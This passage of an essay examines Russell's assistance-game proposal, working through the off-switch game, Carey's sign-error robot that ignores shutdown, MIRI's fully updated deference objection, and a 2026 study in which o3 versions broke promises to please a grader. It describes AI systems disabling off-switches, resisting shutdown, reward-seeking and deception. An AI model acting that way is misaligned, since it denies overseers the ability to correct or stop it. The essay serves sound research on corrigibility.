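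Nobody would choose that code, but it shows that the players need some shared understanding of what actions mean. The 2016 paper finds the best pair of strategies by assuming that designers can program both players in advance, an assumption it calls "clearly infeasible in reality". The game gives the person and the robot good reasons to communicate but leaves open how they come to understand each other, so Wiener's worry about incomplete communication of purpose still applies.

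The paper also tested teaching in a simulation. A demonstrator steered a robot around a grid in which some areas carried more reward than others, and the robot then had to find its own way from a random starting point. An "expert" demonstration went straight to the area with the highest reward and stayed there. An "instructive" one also visited other good areas, which gave the robot a better picture of the whole grid. Over 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot did markedly better after instructive demonstrations. The demonstrator was an algorithm, so the result shows that instructive demonstrations would help, but not that real people would give them.

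### The off-switch game

Omohundro argued that a machine with a definite objective has a reason to disable its off-switch. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analyzed how that reason changes when the machine is unsure of the objective. Nate Soares and colleagues had earlier proposed adjusting a machine's utility function to make it accept shutdown. According to *The Off-Switch Game*, this could at best make the machine indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

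In the off-switch game a robot is considering some action that would be worth U to a person. U may be positive or negative, and the robot has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the person, for instance by disabling the switch. This is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can announce its plan and wait. The person then either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

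The robot has only a probability distribution over U. The person knows U and, in the basic version of the game, never makes a mistake, so she lets the robot go ahead when U is at least 0 and otherwise switches it off. Waiting for her decision therefore always yields the larger of U and 0, and the expected value of waiting is E[max(U, 0)], where E is the probability-weighted average. A robot that decides alone must choose without knowing U. Its expected value is E[U] if it acts and 0 if it switches itself off, so the best it can do is max(E[U], 0).

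Waiting can never be worse than this. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U, so its average is at least E[U]. It is also never below 0, so its average is at least 0. Together these give

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, because either decision it made alone would sometimes be a mistake.

Suppose U is +30 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 20 = 10, and switching off has a value of 0. If the robot waits, the person allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18. The gain of 8 over acting at once is the expected harm that the person prevents. *Human Compatible* has an example with the same three values, in which the robot Robby may book Harriet an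 expensive hotel and considers every value of the booking to her from −40 to +60 equally likely.

All of this depends on the person's decision carrying information about U. If lightning instead hit the switch 40 per cent of the time, whether the action was good or bad, waiting would be worth only 0.6 × 10 = 6, and the robot would do better to disable the switch and act.

A robot that is already fairly sure of our preferences gains much less from waiting. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, changes the hotel's range to between −10 and +90, so Robby is 90 per cent sure that Harriet will like it. Booking at once is worth 40 and asking her first is worth 40.5. The theorem still holds, but if the interruption left Harriet even 1 unit worse off, Robby would book without asking. Russell accepts this consequence because Harriet's time is valuable, and for hotels he is surely right, but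 it is harder to accept for an off-switch. He promises that the machine will never be completely certain of our preferences, which keeps the gain from waiting above zero but doesn't keep it large enough to outweigh a small loss.

Russell's essay counts the game as at least one case of a provably beneficial system. The proof is sound, but it assumes an idealised, rational person. In *Human Compatible*, Russell compares this to an engineer's assumption that a beam is perfectly rigid, and says that the assumption about humans is probably much worse. The proof also assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. The off-switch paper points out that a robot with another source might disable its switch, learn what it needed to know and only then decide whether to act. Finally, the proof assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows.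 *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption.

### Three principles

*Human Compatible*, which Russell published in October 2019, restates the proposal as three principles:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
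3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Russell means these principles as a guide for researchers and developers, not as laws for a machine to obey. In an earlier version, in his slides, he used the term human "values". He changed the word to "preferences" in the book because readers took "values" to mean a moral code that he or somebody else would install. He wants the machine to learn to predict which life each person would prefer, and that could mean billions of separate models.

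Under the first principle, the machine places no value on its own existence. It may still protect itself, but only for the sake of people, for example because its owner would be unhappy about paying for repairs. The second principle is also needed, because a machine that was certain it already knew what we wanted would ignore people shouting at it to stop. Nothing they said could change its beliefs about their preferences.

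The third principle ties preferences to human behaviour, which the machine can observe. Russell argues that if a preference would make no difference to any choice a person might face, it is probably meaningless to say it exists. The machine should learn from behaviour without copying it. Russell's example is an official who demands bribes for building permits because his salary won't pay for his children to go to university. The machine should learn that he badly wants his children to be educated, and look for a way to help that harms nobody else.

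### Two reasons to think it practical

Russell's essay is optimistic partly because there is so much evidence of human preferences. People have written about and filmed an enormous range of human actions, along with other people's reactions to them. Russell expects that we will be able to build models of human preferences from this record long before we have superintelligent AI. *Human Compatible* adds that even tedious Sumerian and Egyptian records of copper traded for barley reveal something about what people wanted. So does the way we arrange our homes. A visitor who found vases in the middle of every table, never at the edge, could work out that we don't want them to fall and break.

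This makes it likely that a machine could learn a great deal about ordinary preferences. It would probably learn less about choices that nobody has yet faced, and a superintelligent machine could create many of those. The record contains much more about the price of barley than about how people would want to live in a world run largely by machines, so the machine would have to ask people about such choices.

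The other reason is that companies have a commercial incentive to build robots that understand what people care about, well before anyone builds a superintelligent one. A domestic robot that finds the refrigerator empty might cook the family cat, because it knows the cat's nutritional value but not its sentimental value. Russell writes that one such accident would put the whole domestic-robot industry out of business.

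The incentive is real, but it works best for failures that customers notice and can blame on the product, as they would with the cat. A machine that served its owner well while slowly harming everyone else might sell very well. Russell also recognizes that competition can work against safety. In *Human Compatible*, he describes how the race to release the first fully autonomous car made careful engineering seem less important than impressive demonstrations and early launches.

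## Does the proposal hold up?

The off-switch proof assumes that the person never makes a mistake. We can see how much this assumption matters by returning to the robot whose action is worth either +30 or −20 to her, and supposing that she sometimes makes mistakes.

### When deferring stops paying

Suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, either blocking a good action or letting a bad one through. If the robot thinks the action is good with probability 0.6, waiting for her is worth

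0.6 × 30 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e* = 18 − 26*e*.

Acting at once is still worth 10, so waiting is better only if *e* is below 8/26, or about 0.31. She could be wrong nearly a third of the time and the robot would still do well to ask her. But the margin shrinks quickly as the robot becomes more confident:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Waiting is better if *e* is below |
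|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 0.31 |
| 80% | 20 | 0.14 |
| 95% | 27.5 | 0.034 |
| 99% | 29.5 | 0.007 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more forgiving model of human error, in which people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake, but they find the same trade-off. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Offering the toddler an off-switch would be irresponsible, because the car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge. Designers can't avoid the trade-off by making the robot uncertain about everything, either. A robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and excess uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from.

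One reply is that fading deference does no harm, because a machine that knows our preferences doesn't need stopping. The numbers support this as long as the robot's confidence is justified. If the robot is 95 per cent sure and the person errs one time in 20, acting is worth 27.5 on average and waiting about 27.0, so asking her loses about half a point.

Now suppose the robot's 95 per cent is wrong, and such actions are good only half the time. Acting is then worth 5 and waiting 13.75. The robot still calculates 27.5 for acting and 27.0 for waiting, so it acts, and she loses 8.75. The switch is most valuable in this case, where the robot's own figures favour acting over waiting.

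Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a single programming error can create this trap. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. One robot in ten has a sign error in its code and calculates 2 + 52θ instead. When that robot learns that θ is 1, it calculates that the risky action is worth 54 and takes it, whatever the person says. This happens in 5 per cent of games. The resulting average loss across all games is 2.5, which is more than the most the person could gain on average from the other games.

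A shutdown command makes no difference, because the faulty robot still decides whether to obey. Better evidence would not help either, because the robot can learn the right value of θ and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

Carey's remedy is a small, separately verified module that shuts the robot down on command, whatever the rest of the program calculates. In his game this raises the person's expected reward to 0.9. The remedy fails if the robot can avoid reaching the point where the module could stop it, so the robot also needs a reason to leave the module alone. Carey thought designers could probably build such a system within the assistance-game framework. His paper is therefore more an argument for adding to Russell's proposal than for abandoning it.

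### "Fully updated deference"

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group in Berkeley, raises a more general objection. A robot defers to people because they know something about its objective that it doesn't. But it might do better by staying on, finding out what they know, and then acting without them. If it can foresee this, it has a reason now to stop people from switching it off.

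Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with a robot that is certain that people want a universe full of paper clips and unsure only about the colour. The robot asks them, learns that they like red, and makes red paper clips despite their protests. The post includes an exchange between Russell and MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky.

Russell answered that this robot assigns zero probability to everything people really want, which no sensible designer would allow. A robot should start with a broad range of possible preferences, and act cautiously and ask permission while it narrows them down. Even if the range left out people's true preferences but included something 0.1 per cent different, people would still get at least 99.9 per cent of the benefit.

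Yudkowsky replied that a machine stops investigating when further evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. It then acts on the average of the remaining possibilities. He thought any learning rule anyone could currently state would leave that average far from human values.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the main question is whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. Carey's sign error is one way this could happen. Russell is right that the paper-clip robot is a badly designed example, but he assumes what he needs to show when he uses the 0.1 per cent figure. That figure measures the error by how much people lose, and a small error in *describing* what they want can make them lose a great deal, as Russell's own essay points out with the example of oxygen in the atmosphere.

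### When the machine knows more

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, keep the person rational and the robot's model correct, but let each of them see something the other can't. Russell is a co-author. In their main example, an assistant has some code for deleting a person's files. The code suits either an old or a new version of her operating system. She knows which version she has and the assistant knows which code it has, and all four combinations are equally likely. Running the code is worth:

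| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks first, she refuses on the old system, where running unknown code is worth −1 on average, and agrees on the new one, where it is worth +2. The average over both systems is then 1. It rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The best assistant therefore sometimes bypasses the person even though she makes no mistakes.

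If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she would run only code that matched her system, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer if it can pass on everything it has observed. But in some of their games, giving the person more information or allowing a limited exchange of messages makes the best assistant defer less. A superintelligent machine would probably have much more to report than anyone could take in, so Wiener's problem of incomplete communication would also apply to what the machine tells people.

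### Can behaviour reveal preferences?

Russell admits that people are irrational, inconsistent, weak-willed and limited in how much they can work out, so their actions don't always show what they want. For example, one player usually loses a game of chess, "but not on purpose!" He concludes that robots will need much better cognitive models of humans.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that observation alone can't supply such a model. They treat behaviour as the product of two hidden things, a reward function and a "planner" that turns the reward into actions, with all its biases and mistakes. Many different pairs produce the same behaviour. The losing chess player may have wanted to win and played badly, wanted to lose and played well, or had no preference about anything and moved her pieces out of habit.

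Watching more games wouldn't help, because the proof holds even if the machine can predict what the person would do in every situation. Preferring the simplest explanation wouldn't help either. "She wants to do whatever she does" requires little more than a description of her behaviour, while the sensible explanation has to describe both her desires and her mistakes. Reversing both the reward and the planner gives a third explanation, which is about as simple as the sensible one but would lead the machine to do the opposite of what she wants.

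Designers therefore have to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want or how they tend to go wrong. This weakens Russell's third principle, since human behaviour can't be the only source of information about preferences. The task isn't hopeless, though, because people often agree when they judge one another's mistakes, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that humans share such assumptions. A machine could ask the chess player whether she meant to lose, provided its designers had built in the assumption that people usually mean what they say.

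Russell's proposal replaces the problem of specifying human preferences with the problem of specifying how a machine should learn them, which looks easier. In the exchange at Astral Codex Ten, Russell compared this to writing down an algorithm for square roots instead of guessing the square root of a huge number. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves, but he didn't think anyone had found the rule.

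Even a rational person's actions can leave her goal unclear. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyses the case where the same action is best under two different goals. Suppose a robot considers both goals equally likely. The person's true goal has one best action, and the other goal has two, including that one. If people choose at random between equally good actions, seeing the shared action raises the robot's confidence in the true goal only from 1/2 to 2/3. Choosing more reliably wouldn't make the person's goal any clearer. She would have to do something that distinguishes the two goals, as Harriet does when she makes one paper clip and one staple.

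Some difficulties would remain even if a machine knew everyone's preferences perfectly. People want incompatible things, and Russell notes that philosophers and social scientists have struggled with this for millennia. For people who enjoy the suffering of others, he suggests that it may be best to "zero out such preferences". Most readers will agree, but the designers would then be imposing a moral judgement of their own, which the proposal otherwise tries to avoid.

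### Proof and faith

George Dyson, a historian of technology, wrote the chapter that follows Russell's in the anthology. In the manuscript at Epstein Exposed, he writes that "Provably 'good' AI is a myth" and that our relationship with true AI will always be a matter of faith. He bases this on his own law that any system complicated enough to behave intelligently is too complicated to understand. He adds that people can still build things they don't understand.

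Dyson doesn't argue for his law, but his last remark describes modern AI well. He expected the danger to come from analog computing. Instead, developers train huge neural networks on digital computers, and nobody can fully explain how the trained networks work.

But Dyson's objection confuses two kinds of proof. Russell's proof would be about the formal problem F, not the insides of a machine, so the machine's complexity doesn't matter. Someone must then show that a particular machine solves F, and Dyson's doubt is a serious objection to this second step. Carey's robot is a simple example, because the off-switch theorem is true but doesn't apply to a robot with one wrong sign.

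F also differs from the real world. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies an assistant that serves a person over many rounds while her preferences change, even if an adversary chooses the changes. This is more realistic than a fixed θ, but the model still assumes a finite list of possible preferences and a reward function that gives every combination of actions and preferences a number from 0 to 1. A theorem can't show that real people fit this description, so "provably beneficial" is misleading when applied to a product, though it can reasonably describe a property of F.

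### Machines without a written purpose

Russell warns about objectives that people write down wrongly, but nobody writes down one complete objective for a language model. Developers train it to predict human text, then to imitate good answers, and then to produce work that scores well with a grader, which may be a person, another model or an automatic test. Any purposes the model ends up with come from all of this training.

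Russell's optimism about the written record has held up well. Language models have learned a great deal about human preferences from it, and any of them can explain why a family wouldn't want its cat cooked for dinner. But the last stage of their training looks uncomfortably like Russell's example of a bad F, in which the machine maximises a reward that a person gives it.

The resemblance is incomplete because a training score changes the model but doesn't necessarily make it pursue scores. One model might be honest because its developers want honesty, and another because its grader rewards honesty. The two behave alike until the grader starts to reward something else.

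Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell such models apart. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They further trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

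| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The later versions also sided more with the grader against users or developers across 14 other coding evaluations, though the strength of the trend varied. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points.

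OpenAI did not release these versions of o3, and none of them tried to take control of its grader. The result is still good evidence that graded training can produce the motive behind Russell's bad F. In the design he prefers, the machine would ignore a grader's verdict if it learned that people wanted something else, whereas the late version of o3 mostly followed the grader.

OpenAI also states its purposes in ordinary language, in a public Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. In October 2026 the company reorganised the spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Within OpenAI's limits and under human oversight, a model should serve what people value and ordinarily treat their instructions as the clearest signal of that. This is close to Russell's idea that an instruction is evidence of a preference. But a written principle affects a model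 only through training, and Højmark and colleagues warn that training may merely teach a model what graders reward in particular settings.

### Assistance games in practice

Researchers have made some progress in building what Russell proposed. In *AssistanceZero*, which Russell also co-authored, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) present assistance games as an alternative to training on human feedback. They argue that people can be fooled into approving bad work, and that training on their feedback gives a model little reason to stay uncertain or ask questions.

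One test of the idea used a version of the building game Minecraft. A player sees the plan of a house, and an assistant has to help build it without seeing the plan. Both gain a point for each correct block and lose one for each wrong block. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

A standard learning method failed because an assistant that doesn't know the plan mostly places wrong blocks at first, and so learns to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself helped a little. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that this reward could be dangerous, since the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building.

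AssistanceZero uses a neural network to predict the plan and the player's next moves, and a search procedure that uses these predictions to choose what to do. In simulations, a player needed about 245 building actions alone and 179 with the assistant, which built 26 per cent of the house. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper saved only about four actions. Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. If a player removed one misplaced block, the assistant would remove others like it.

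This answers the complaint that assistance games work only in toy problems better than it answers the worries about control. The player knows the plan perfectly, the plan never changes, and the assistant has no off-switch to disable. Laidlaw and colleagues leave language models to future work, but they suggest that one model could play a user with a hidden task while another judges whether the assistant completed it. They expect this to reduce deception, because the judge would be given the real task. But the assistant might learn to satisfy the judge instead of the user.

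### Russell since the essay

Russell doesn't expect language models to lead to general AI on their own. He told the German newspaper Handelsblatt (2026) that they were reaching their limits and that the next generation would combine them with classical algorithms that search through many possible steps. This matters for his proposal because designers can write uncertainty about human preferences directly into a search program, as they did in AssistanceZero, whereas nobody knows how to write it into a trained network. So far, though, the reasoning of the leading models comes largely from graded training.

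In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed it was deceptive. "I think it's about time," Russell said in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. The decision somewhat supports Pinker's view that engineers test a system before they trust it.

According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the interview, Russell called perfect alignment unattainable and regretted having introduced the term in 2014. He thinks it has led people to believe that the only solution is a machine that knows precisely what we want. He also objected to treating alignment as a single step, after which people can leave the system to run by itself. His position has changed less than the headline suggests, because the machine in his 2019 essay never becomes completely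 certain of our preferences either.

Russell's emphasis on regulation goes beyond the essay. InternetUA reports that he criticised a proposal by Anthropic's leadership to slow AI development, and called instead for compulsory government certification before a model reaches the market, as with passenger aircraft. Since no current language model has been proven to solve a suitable F, inspectors would have to rely mainly on tests, and a model that has learned to produce what its grader rewards may pass them for the wrong reason.
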